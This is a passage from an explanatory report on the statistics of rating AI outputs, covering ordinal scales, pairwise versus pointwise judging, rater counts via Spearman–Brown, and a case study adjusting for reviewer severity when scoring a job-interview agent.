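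| Erratic, much better | 5.85 | 2.0 | 4.57 | Miss |

The erratic agent loses points for its worst work but can't earn more than 5 for its best. An ordered-probit model corrects for this only if it estimates a separate spread for each agent. A model that assumes the same spread for both would also favour the steady one. If the spreads are equal and the raters use the same thresholds, the agent with the higher true average is more likely to reach each rating above the lowest, so the average ratings put the agents in the right order, apart from sampling error.

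The correction also has to infer how far the erratic agent's best reports exceeded the top category from an assumed normal distribution, because no rater recorded it. And a client who needs dependable work might sensibly prefer the steady agent anyway. Publishing the number of ratings in each category lets readers see this trade-off, whichever model the evaluator uses.

Ordinal models can also detect smaller differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered-probit models to people's ratings of computer-written text and used the results to simulate new experiments. An ordinal analysis of 50 texts detected real differences about as often as a conventional analysis of 100. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the ordinal model, because an ordinal model generated the data. Still, the method takes little effort to try,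 and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain in a tutorial how to fit such models with free software.

Fitting an ordinal model doesn't remove assumptions made earlier in the analysis. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated answers from language models and from therapists. The researchers subtracted one rating from the other and fitted an ordinal model to the differences. The subtraction already treats the gap between 1 and 3 as equal to the gap between 3 and 5.

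### Scoring one at a time or comparing pairs

A pairwise comparison avoids the question of distances, but it often disagrees with separate scores about which answer is better. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people and a language model, GPT-3.5, rated answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. They scored single answers from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better of two answers, with "equal" allowed. The two methods gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons by people and in 58% of 42,000 by the model.

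In most of these conflicts, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the human comparisons and 8.9% of the model's. But among the human comparisons where both methods produced a winner, about a third had opposite winners.

The change of scale may not explain all of this disagreement, because people also disagree when they use the same method. A fourth person's pairwise choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between people's scores and their pairwise choices comes to about 63%, so changing the method caused about as much disagreement as changing the person.

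The rating method could still affect which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one automatic selector on scores and another on pairwise choices, and had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared answers in pairs, the selector trained on pairs raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the selector trained on pairs gained 4.3 points and the one trained on scores gained 5.0, a difference too small to tell them apart with 553 test questions.

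*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether irrelevant features sway pairwise comparisons more than separate scores, using four open language models as judges. The researchers rewrote the answer a judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts alone. The judge switched to the edited answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only about 9% of the time when it scored the answers separately. When both answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time.

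A coarse score may look robust simply because it rarely changes. Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this objection. When one answer broke a formatting instruction and also sounded assertive, scoring the answers separately still reliably identified the better one, while accuracy fell sharply when they were compared in pairs. But breaking an instruction is a fairly obvious fault. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which tested model judges of speech, found that adding silence to a recording left one judge's whole-number score unchanged in 84% to 86% of cases. In pairs, the same judge picked the padded recording only about 7% of the time, which shows a preference that its scores were too coarse to reveal.

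Pairwise comparisons seem to be more sensitive than scores to every difference, relevant or not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how reliably one model judge could distinguish AI systems if it had unlimited questions. With scores from 0 to 5, reliability levelled off between 0.80 and 0.93 for current judges, depending on the benchmark, because each judge is biased towards particular systems. With pairwise comparisons, it reached 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so an evaluator has to show each pair in both orders.

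There is less evidence about people, but it also favours pairwise comparison when the criterion is vague. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings by scoring them and by comparing them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more under pairwise comparison on all five criteria, with the largest gain for overall quality and the smallest for colour. Agreement was measured with Kendall's W, which depends only on rank order, so differences in strictness alone can't explain the gain. The study has no human equivalent of the 35% and 9% from Tripathi and colleagues, and an assertive tone might sway a professional less than a language model.

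### How many points, and what they mean

More categories can record finer differences if raters use them consistently. Under the ordered-probit model, a yes-or-no verdict that splits the outputs evenly keeps 64% of the information about an agent's average that the raters' exact impressions would provide. Three well-placed categories keep 81%, and five keep 92%. These figures assume that a finer scale doesn't make the ratings noisier.

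Where the thresholds fall can matter more than how many there are. If 95% of outputs get a yes, only 22% of the information is kept, and the evaluator needs almost three times as many ratings as with an even split between yes and no. Information is also lost when scores crowd at the top of a longer scale, which is called a ceiling effect. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of the scores were above 4 out of 7. People often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time. People's scores tied in 40.8% of comparisons, and in two-thirds of those ties, one answer was preferred in the pairwise judgement. Some of these preferences will have been arbitrary, but pairwise comparison can at least separate two answers that both deserve a 7. A more demanding description of the top category can also reduce the crowding.

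In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included chatbot answers, summaries and possibly toxic statements.

| Scale | ICC, average of 12 students | ICC, one student | ICC, students' average against models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
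| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The values for one student are calculated from the panel values with the ICC formula given earlier. They differ more between scales than the panel values do, because averaging twelve people's ratings removes most of the noise. The shortest scale did best overall, but on chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench, students and models agreed most on the 0–10 scale (0.570 against 0.517). With 25 items, that difference could easily be due to chance.

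Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so a student could give 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore compares ranges of numbers and can't show whether six categories are better than eleven. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) did vary the number of categories, and found a model rater more consistent with three levels than with two or four. But it tested this on only one robot task, opening a drawer, which is very different from writing a tax memo.

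The best evidence on how a middle option affects agreement comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which nine experts and model judges rated 303 long reports by AI research agents against detailed criteria. Each verdict was "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". Agreement between experts and models, measured by macro F1 (an average over the verdict categories that runs from 0 to 1), was 0.53 to 0.57. When the researchers merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", agreement rose to 0.72 to 0.76.

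Part of that rise is automatic, because random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common categories and 0.5 with two. Adjusting for this reduces the typical gap from 0.19 to about 0.15, so the middle option seems to cause real disagreement. But nobody in this experiment answered a yes-or-no question. Raters forced to choose might have called some of the partial cases satisfied and disagreed about which ones.

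Merging the categories lowered the three agents' scores by six to eight percentage points but didn't change their ranking. It also gives a score of zero both to a report that partly meets all ten criteria and to one that meets none, although the first might take an afternoon to fix and the second might need a complete rewrite.

Written anchors can make categories less ambiguous. An anchor is a description or example of what a category means, such as "usable after an hour of editing". When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, agreement between experts and models rose by about one to four percentage points. When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. Howcroft and Rieser report that human raters agreed more when an earlier text-rating study was repeated with clearer definitions and training.

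### Choosing a scale for a long report

None of these experiments had professionals rate the same long report on several scales, so choosing a scale depends partly on inference. The purpose of the rating matters most. Pairwise comparisons can show which of two agents is better, and the results combine into a win rate, as in the later case of GDPval. But *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a pairwise verdict can't express that both outputs are bad. To determine whether a client could use a report, raters have to judge it on its own.

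Length also weakens the case for comparing work in pairs. Two short answers fit side by side on a screen, but a rater has to read two 40-page reports one after the other and remember the first. Listeners have the same difficulty with long audio clips. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared human ratings of text and audio, warns that listeners may favour whichever clip came last. For audio, it recommends continuous ratings over a binary choice, because an evaluator can adjust them afterwards for the order of the clips. This probably applies to long documents too, although the study didn't test them.

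For usability, the evidence best supports a short scale whose points describe what the client would have to do next: discard the report, repair it substantially, edit it lightly or send it as it is. Raters can still record partial success, but they estimate the remaining work instead of choosing a vague label such as "partly satisfactory". The freelance projects discussed later use a three-point acceptance scale. Yes-or-no answers are better for narrow factual checks, such as whether a report includes the filing deadline, because these have few partial cases.

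A team can test its scale on a small sample before it pays for hundreds of expert hours. *DISRQAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of computer-enhanced images, had people judge 50 images in pairs and on two versions of a rating scale, one with the original image shown for reference and one without. Scores given without the original matched the pairwise results more closely, so the whole dataset was rated that way, on five categories. A pilot on reports could also show whether nearly all of them land in the top category, while the team can still rewrite the anchors.

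## Three clinicians per answer, and how to divide a rating budget

After choosing a scale, a team must decide how many people should rate each output. Three is a common choice, and a study of diabetes advice shows how reliable three ratings can be. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared answers written by clinicians with those of the language model GPT-5.1. The questions were typical of patients who use continuous glucose monitors, wearable sensors that track glucose levels day and night.

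The researchers built 12 cases from real glucose records and fictional patient histories, and set 12 questions for each case. Six senior British specialists each answered the 24 questions for two cases, and the model answered all 144. Three of the specialists then rated each of the 288 answers, and none rated their own, which produced 864 ratings. Each rating had six marks from 1 to 5, for clinical accuracy, adherence to guidelines, actionability (clear and feasible next steps), personalisation, clarity and empathy. The overall score was the average of the six marks.

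The paper calls the system a conversational agent, but the language model only wrote one answer per question. Ordinary code calculated the glucose statistics and fetched two reference passages for each question. The results are therefore about a language model's answers, not the work of an agent that uses tools over many steps, although the statistical problem is the same for both.

### The model against the clinicians

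The model's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58. After allowing for differences between cases and between raters, the estimated gap was 0.78 points, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.87. The model scored higher on all six criteria, with the largest gap on empathy (1.06) and the smallest on guideline adherence (0.50). Raters flagged a major safety concern in three of the 432 ratings for each source.

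The raters didn't know who had written each answer, but they guessed correctly in 81% of ratings, so their opinion of AI could have affected their marks. The model's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73, although the researchers had suggested that the clinicians write 150 to 250. Adjusting for word count gave no sign that length explained the gap in marks, but this adjustment is weak because nearly all the long answers came from the model. The comparison may partly show that specialists write short answers when nobody is waiting for a reply.

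Raters' comments also show a difference that the safety counts don't. Raters could comment when they flagged an answer, and 20 of the 23 comments were about the model. Thirteen of those 20 concerned the British health service's rules on who can receive GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity.

### What more raters add

For the overall score, a single clinician's ratings had an ICC of 0.272, meaning that about 27% of the variance in ratings came from real differences between answers. Averaging the ratings of three clinicians raised the ICC to 0.529, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

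Let V be the variance of quality between answers, and E the variance that raters add through severity and noise. The reliability of a single rating is

ρ = V / (V + E)

Averaging k raters leaves the quality of the answer unchanged and divides the variance of their errors by k, provided that the errors are independent:

ρₖ = V / (V + E/k)

From the first equation, E/V = (1 − ρ)/ρ. Dividing the second equation through by V and substituting gives

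ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the overall score, this is 3 × 0.272/(1 + 2 × 0.272) = 0.816/1.544 ≈ 0.528, which matches the published 0.529 apart from rounding. For clinical accuracy, a single-rater ICC of 0.087 becomes 0.261/1.174 ≈ 0.222, against a published 0.223. These matches confirm only the arithmetic, because the published single-rater and three-rater ICCs for each score come from the same variances.

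The formula also works for adding questions to a test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a 50-question benchmark whose reliability of 0.80 would rise to 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200.

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability ρ*:

k = [ρ* / (1 − ρ*)] × [(1 − ρ) / ρ]

For a target of 0.8, the first factor is 4. The overall score needs 4 × 0.728/0.272 ≈ 10.7, or 11 raters, and clinical accuracy needs 4 × 0.913/0.087 ≈ 42 raters. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for both ends of each single-rater interval.

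| Criterion | ICC, one rater (95% interval) | ICC, three raters | Raters for 0.8 | Range from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 (0.007–0.159) | 0.223 | 42 | 22 to over 500 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 (0.023–0.181) | 0.254 | 36 | 19 to 170 |
| Clarity | 0.214 (0.140–0.292) | 0.449 | 15 | 10 to 25 |
| Personalisation | 0.219 (0.141–0.290) | 0.457 | 15 | 10 to 25 |
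| Actionability | 0.324 (0.245–0.400) | 0.590 | 9 | 6 to 13 |
| Empathy | 0.324 (0.243–0.405) | 0.590 | 9 | 6 to 13 |
| Overall score | 0.272 (0.193–0.342) | 0.529 | 11 | 8 to 17 |

The figure of 42 is therefore little more than a guess. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the answers, which accounts for the choice of answers but not for the choice of the six clinicians.

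Accuracy has the lowest reliability, which is worrying because it arguably matters most to a patient. The specialists agreed much better on whether an answer was kind.

Adding criteria improves reliability much less than adding raters. If the six marks were independent readings of the same quality, averaging them would raise one clinician's reliability from about 0.21, the mean of the six ICCs, to about 0.62, but the actual figure is 0.272. The criteria may measure partly different things, but a more likely reason is that a clinician who is strict on one criterion is also strict on the others.

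Nor will more raters remove an error that they all share, such as a general tendency to overrate long answers.

### Why reliability looks low when the answers are good

Reliability depends on how much the outputs differ, as the earlier example of very similar reports showed. When they differ too little, psychologists call the problem restricted range. In *Assessing the Quality and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 Responses to Patient Questions* (2025), experts rated answers about hip surgery, and nearly all the scores were 4 or 5. Agreement exceeded 90% in three of the four areas, but the ICCs were close to zero.

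For example, suppose two reviewers rate the same 20 answers, and each gives nineteen 5s and one 4, but they give the 4 to different answers. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%, but the ICC is about −0.06 because they disagree on both answers that received a 4. There was almost no variation between answers to detect, and the estimate happened to fall just below zero, so it isn't meaningful evidence that the reviewers agree less than chance would predict.

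The hip surgery paper treats its low ICCs as a statistical artefact and prefers the agreement percentages. That is reasonable for judging whether the answers were good. But the percentages don't show that the experts could pick out the weaker answers, because the percentages would be just as high if the experts had given every answer a 5.

Mixing sources of different quality raises the ICC. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (2026), nine experts rated 60 answers from three sources, and the single-rater ICC was 0.93 across all the answers. It was lower within each source, so the researchers drew their main conclusions about the sources and treated comparisons of individual answers as descriptive.

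The diabetes study combines both effects. Within the model's answers, the single-rater ICC was only 0.154, and within the clinicians' answers it was 0.045. Most of the agreement behind the pooled 0.272 was agreement that the model's answers were better, as a rough calculation shows:

1. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.57 for the model and 0.90 for the clinicians, which gives an average variance of 0.57 within a source. (The paper describes these as spreads of three-rater averages, but they fit the published ICCs only as spreads of single ratings.)
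2. With half the answers from each source, a gap of 0.78 adds (0.78/2)² ≈ 0.15, for a total variance of 0.72.
3. An ICC of 0.272 means that real differences between answers account for 0.272 × 0.72 ≈ 0.20.
4. The gap between the sources therefore makes up 0.15 of that 0.20, or about three-quarters.

For clinical accuracy, the same calculation shows that the gap between the sources could account for all the observed agreement. On its own, the gap would produce an ICC of about 0.10, slightly more than the 0.087 observed. Because the interval is wide, raters could still have agreed somewhat on which of the model's answers were more accurate, but these ratings don't show it.

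Restricted range can't be the whole explanation, because the clinicians' answers had more varied scores but a lower ICC. Rater severity and noise added a variance of about 0.77 to the ratings of the clinicians' answers and 0.27 to the ratings of the model's answers. Perhaps some raters forgave a 40-word answer from a busy colleague and others didn't. The difference between the two ICCs could also be due to chance (p = 0.085).

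Low reliability is common in this kind of study. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026), three raters judged models' answers about spinal surgery. ICCs ranged from 0.154 to 0.524 for a single rater and from 0.353 to 0.768 for the average of three. The researchers called their comparisons of the models on clarity, relevance and patient safety provisional, because even the three-rater averages were unreliable on those criteria.

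### Too few raters for an answer, enough for a system

Given the variances above, the average of three clinicians' scores for one answer has a standard error of about 0.42. A 95% interval for that answer extends 0.8 points to each side, which is roughly the gap between the model and the clinicians. Assuming normally distributed scores, the panel would correctly pick the better of two randomly chosen model answers about 70% of the time.

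Yet the same ratings give an average gap between the sources of 0.78 ± 0.09 points, because errors that are large for one answer mostly cancel over 144 answers. Someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is safe to send needs many more raters, but they may not be necessary for finding out which system writes better answers on average.

Suppose an agent performs N tasks, each receives K ratings, and R raters share the work equally. The variance of its average score is

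variance of the mean = task variance/N + rater variance/R + noise variance/(N × K)

Task variance is how much the true quality of the agent's work differs from task to task, and rater variance is how much raters differ in severity. Suppose the task variance is 1, the noise variance is 2, and the team can collect 60 ratings. Ignoring rater severity, the variance of the average score is 1/60 + 2/60 = 0.050 with 60 tasks rated once, and 1/20 + 2/60 ≈ 0.083 with 20 tasks rated three times. The noise term is the same because there are 60 ratings either way, so the difference comes entirely from the number of tasks.

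The next table adds a rater variance of 0.25.

| How the team spends 60 ratings | No rater variance | 3 raters | 12 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, one rating each | 0.050 | 0.133 | 0.071 |
| 30 tasks, two ratings each | 0.067 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| 20 tasks, three ratings each | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.104 |

With three raters, severity contributes 0.083 no matter how many tasks they rate. Going from three raters to 12 helps more than going from 20 tasks to 60, and it costs little if the new raters are as easy to recruit as the first three. The formula treats each rater's severity as constant, but severity can change over time.

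Having the same raters judge both agents removes the raters' general strictness from the comparison, but not each rater's preference for one agent's style. The error from those preferences also shrinks only with more raters. The diabetes study's interval of 0.69 to 0.87 leaves out this error because the statistical model allowed raters to differ in strictness but not in how much they preferred the AI model's answers. If the gap between the AI model's scores and the clinicians' scores varied across the six raters with a standard deviation of 0.4, that alone would add a standard error of 0.4/√6 ≈ 0.16, more than three times the 0.046 that the published interval implies. The gap would still be clearly above zero. The human side of the comparison is open to a similar doubt because only six clinicians wrote the answers.

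Generalizability theory, the method for splitting variance among its sources, sets a standard order for these calculations. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, an evaluator first estimates each variance from a trial set of ratings, then calculates how many tasks and raters would reach a target reliability. The money should go to more raters if the largest source of error is their disagreement about particular systems, and to more tasks if systems differ mainly in which tasks they do well.

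### Expensive tasks and variable agents

The comparison of 60 tasks with 20 assumes that tasks are free. For an agent's work they often aren't, since someone has to write a realistic brief, collect the client's files and pay for the agent's run. If we ignore rater variance again, the best number of ratings per task is

K = √[(noise variance / task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a rating)]

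With the variances of 2 and 1 and equal costs, this is √2 ≈ 1.4, so one or two ratings per task are best. Three are best when a task costs between three and six times as much as a rating.

This is a reasonable defence of the diabetes design. Collecting one rating each for three times as many answers would have narrowed the interval for the gap by only about 7%, given the variances above, because answers from the same source differed so little in quality. It would also have required the specialists to write 432 answers instead of 144.

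An agent may also produce a good report on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday from the same brief. Three ratings of Monday's report reveal nothing about Tuesday's. If the agent runs each task M times and each result receives K ratings, the formula becomes

variance of the mean = task variance/N + run variance/(N × M) + rater variance/R + noise variance/(N × M × K)

Take a run variance of 0.5 and the same 60 ratings, again without rater variance:

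- 60 tasks, one run, one rating: 0.058
- 20 tasks, three runs, one rating each: 0.092
- 20 tasks, one run, three ratings: 0.108

So a team with only 20 tasks should usually use each rating on a new run, provided that runs are cheap. But with one rating per run, the team can't tell an unlucky run from a harsh rating. Separating them requires several runs of some tasks and several ratings of some runs. GDPval, a later case, has three samples and three graders. In the diabetes study, the model answered each question only once, so the differences between its answers reflect both the difficulty of the questions and the luck of a single attempt.

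### Why simulation studies give opposite advice

The formula favours many tasks with one rating each, but some prominent simulations recommend dozens of ratings per item. They answer a different question.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical distributions to people's ratings of toxic and offensive posts, then used them to generate responses for an artificial crowd and two artificial models. Model A's responses came from the same distribution as the crowd's, while Model B's were slightly distorted, so a good test should find that A is closer to the crowd. For a fixed total number of responses, the test became more sensitive with fewer items and more responses per item, up to 100 each. With 1,000 items, detecting the difference by mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's mean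 response to an item and the crowd's) took at least 25 raters per item.

Averaging distances over many items doesn't cancel the noise in them, because a distance is never negative. Suppose single responses have a standard deviation of 1, Model A has no systematic error, and Model B is off by 0.5 on every item, too high on some and too low on others. With one response per item from the crowd and from each model, Model A's average distance from the crowd is 1.13 and Model B's is 1.20, nearly all of it noise. With 25 responses each, the distances are 0.23 and 0.51. When scores are averaged instead, errors in opposite directions do cancel, so it matters much less which item a rating belongs to.

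When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which A was closer than B, adding items helped more than adding responses per item. Noise affects this count only when it is large enough to reverse the order of A and B on an item.

In the later simulations by Pandita and colleagues, which resampled real raters, the best number of ratings per item still depended on the metric and the data. For safety ratings of chatbot conversations, measures that compare the full spread of opinion needed 1,000 ratings (100 per conversation) to detect a moderate distortion, while accuracy against the majority vote needed 5,000 (40 per conversation). For comments on social media, one rating per comment was best for majority-vote accuracy. Drawing on related results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend adding items to check whether a model matches the majority and adding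 raters to capture the range of opinion. They say that capturing this range often takes more than 10 raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested whether a team that repeated its evaluation would rank the systems in the same order, which is closer to what a buyer of agents wants to know. Thirteen professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for each document. The researchers converted the errors into scores using fixed weights, then drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in another. With the same number of ratings,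 rankings were consistently more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice.

Who rated what mattered even more. The English–German rankings were about twice as stable when one translator judged all the systems' versions of a document as when the researchers assigned versions without any such rule. This is the effect described above, measured on real raters: a rater's severity cancels out when the same person judges every system.

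*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, when people's imperfect labels are used to compare two programs that give yes-or-no answers, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better program if the budget is large enough. A simplified version of the argument compares single labels with a majority vote of three. If each labeller is right 70% of the time, the vote is right 78.4% of the time. Wrong labels shrink the visible gap between the programs to 40% of its true size with single labels and 57% with votes. The vote therefore makes the visible gap 1.42 times as large, and it can never make it more than 1.5 times as large. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is a larger gain.

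| Study | What decides the winner | Raters | Best number of ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homan and colleagues | Mainly distance from a crowd's responses | Simulated, independent from item to item | Up to about 100 |
| Pandita and colleagues | Distance from a crowd, or match with its majority | Resampled from real raters, tracked across items | 1 to 100 |
| Riley and colleagues | Average error score | 13 professional translators | 1 (compared only with 2) |
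| Dorner and Hardt | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | Independent, right more often than wrong | 1 |

The raters differ as much as the metrics. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, and an evaluator may want to measure how much ordinary readers' views vary. Professional translators marking errors have much less room to disagree, although one may call an error minor and another major. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not hold for untrained raters. They also mention an earlier study with untrained raters, by Graham and others, which asked for at least 15 ratings per item. The goal there was an accurate score for each item, so we would expect a number of that size from the Spearman–Brown formula.

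There is usually no crowd response for an agent's long deliverable to match. For complex outputs, Homan and colleagues suggest comparing the ratings that each system receives, using a metric that needs no such reference. If that metric is an average score, the argument for rating more tasks applies, as does Dorner and Hardt's exception for items that are expensive to obtain.

A team that rates every task only once can't estimate its raters' noise. Rating a few tasks twice solves this with little loss of precision. With the earlier variances of 1 and 2, a budget of 60 ratings covers 50 tasks if ten of them get a second rating. The variance of the mean is then 0.056, compared with 0.050 for 60 tasks rated once, and the ten pairs give a rough estimate of how far two raters differ on the same work.

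## An interviewing agent scored by reviewers of different strictness

A company that evaluates an agent for months rarely keeps the same reviewers throughout. If a stricter reviewer joins halfway, the average score falls even if the agent hasn't changed. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) measured this effect on Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1.

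Between March and August 2026, three reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Their checklist had nine groups of criteria: conversation structure, interruption handling, latency (the agent's delay before it answers), speech pacing, coherence, synchronisation of sound and picture, freezes, audio quality and interview outcome. A recording's score on each group is the share of items it passed, and the index is the average of the nine scores. Zhang and Esposito express the index in standard deviations, so 1 is the typical spread of scores between recordings. The reviewers also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or lost data.

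Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch and worked alone until the batch of 21 May. Reviewer B scored about half of that batch and of each later one. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch.

### Why overlap makes severity measurable

The study's model has the same three parts as the one at the start of this report:

score = state of the agent in that batch + reviewer severity + noise

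Here severity is added, so a strict reviewer has a negative value.

Suppose Reviewer A averages 0.5 and Reviewer B averages −0.3 on the same batch. Both watched the same agent over the same two weeks, so apart from noise, the 0.8 gap is the difference in their strictness. If Reviewer A averaged 0.1 on the previous batch, the agent has improved by 0.4, because Reviewer A's strictness affects both averages equally. The reviewers don't have to watch the same recordings, and in this study they divided each batch between them. But the company must then divide it without regard to difficulty, since a reviewer who gets the recordings with the worst connections will look strict.

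Reviewers can also be linked through other reviewers. If A overlaps with B, and B later overlaps with C, the model can compare A with C even though they never shared a batch. If the company had replaced A with B without any overlap, a fall in the average could mean a worse agent or a stricter reviewer, and no statistical method could distinguish the two.

When reviewers score the same work, their scores show only how strict they are relative to each other. Zhang and Esposito set Reviewer A's severity to zero and report all results on A's scale, but this doesn't mean that A was right about the agent and B was wrong.

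### Strict on delays, lenient on critical failures

| Measure | Reviewer B compared with Reviewer A, same batches |
|---|---|
| Index | −0.79 standard deviations |
| Latency | −1.40 standard deviations |
| Conversation structure | −0.13 standard deviations |
| Critical failures flagged | −2.2 percentage points |
| Overall impression | +0.09 standard deviations (could be chance) |

The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variance in the index. Batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%, so the score depended much more on who watched the interview than on when it took place. Reviewer effects this large are not unusual. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* (2020) cites an exam for British physicians in which examiners' strictness accounted for 12% of the variance in marks, and an exam in communication skills where it accounted for 44%, about four times as much as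 the students' ability did.

The two reviewers nearly agreed on whether the video froze, but not on how long a pause is too long. Zhang and Esposito suggest that severity matters most for questions of degree and least for events that either happened or didn't. A single correction for Reviewer B would therefore be wrong for most of the nine groups. Adding 0.79 to all of Reviewer B's scores would undercorrect latency and overcorrect conversation structure, and a company using those scores to decide what to fix next could choose the wrong thing.

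Reviewer B was also more lenient on critical failures. In the batches the two reviewers shared, B's flagging rate was 2.2 percentage points lower than Reviewer A's. The overall gap was larger, at 2.0% of recordings for B and 5.0% for A, because A's figure includes the spring, when failures were more common.

### The improvement that the average hid

A batch's raw average is the state of the agent plus each reviewer's severity, weighted by the share of recordings that reviewer scored. On 9 May, Reviewer A scored everything, so the severity term was zero. On 10 August, Reviewer B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which contributed 0.43 × (−0.79) ≈ −0.34. Between those dates:

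change in raw average = change in the agent + change in reviewers = 0.48 − 0.34 ≈ 0.13

(The rounded figures give 0.14.) The change in reviewers therefore hid nearly three-quarters of the improvement. Over the whole period, the raw index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the adjusted index rose by 0.102.

Scoring more recordings wouldn't have removed this bias, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* makes the same point about model judges.

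The same change of reviewers had the opposite effect on critical failures. Reviewer B flagged fewer of them, so the raw rate fell faster (1.16 percentage points a month) than the adjusted rate (0.78). The adjusted decline could be due to chance. A straight line also fits it poorly, because the estimated rate rose from 2.8% in March to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August.

The company's own summary showed a critical failure rate of 0% for the final batch, which contained only 35 recordings when the researchers collected the data. If the true rate were still 2.5%, a batch of that size would have no critical failures about 41% of the time.

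### The two-stage estimate and its assumptions

Zhang and Esposito first fit a regression with a separate term for every batch and every reviewer. Each batch's estimate is the average score Reviewer A would be expected to give it. They make no assumption at this stage about how the agent changes over time.

The second stage smooths these estimates. It models the agent's state as changing by a random step between batches and estimates the typical step size from the data. The less precise a batch's estimate, the more it moves towards its neighbours. The smoothed index rises from 0.05 in late March to 0.58 on 10 August, an improvement of 0.53 with a standard error of 0.07.

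Besides a fair division of each batch, the method needs three assumptions:

1. The mix of interviews is comparable from batch to batch.
2. The reviewers interpret the checklist in the same way throughout.
3. Each reviewer's severity stays the same.

The first is doubtful. The recordings don't include information about the job, the candidate's device or the network, but the company's other records show that its candidates changed. Software roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August. If the later candidates had better internet connections, for example, the agent would appear to improve.

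The third assumption failed when tested. The gap between Reviewers A and B ranged from −0.53 to −0.90 across the nine batches they shared. A heterogeneity test divides each batch's distance from the overall gap by that batch's sampling error, then adds up the squares. If the gap were constant, the total for nine batches should be about 8. It was 19.0, and a total at least that large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

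This matters more for single batches than for the long-term trend. On 1 June, Reviewer B scored only 0.53 below Reviewer A, but the model corrected B's scores by 0.79. Since B scored about half of that batch, the batch's estimate was about 0.13 too high on A's scale. Errors of this size can't account for an improvement of 0.53 over several months, especially as B scored below A in every batch and the gap showed no steady trend.

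Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no correction for severity, rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, slightly faster than the adjusted rate of 0.102. This is good evidence that the adjustment did not create the improvement. But A's scores could also have risen because A gradually became more lenient, or because A received easier recordings once there was a colleague to take the others.

The smoothing stage also gives a rough idea of how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. Between releases of new versions, the agent's state typically moved by 0.086 standard deviations a week. Over five weeks, random steps of that size add up to √5 × 0.086 ≈ 0.19, about as large as the biggest change around any release (0.20). The 95% interval for the five-week estimate runs from one week to 21, and most of the movement between releases was a single jump in late May that the company's records don't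 explain. The estimate is therefore specific to this agent in this period, and other companies would need to calculate their own.

### When standardising scores removes real differences

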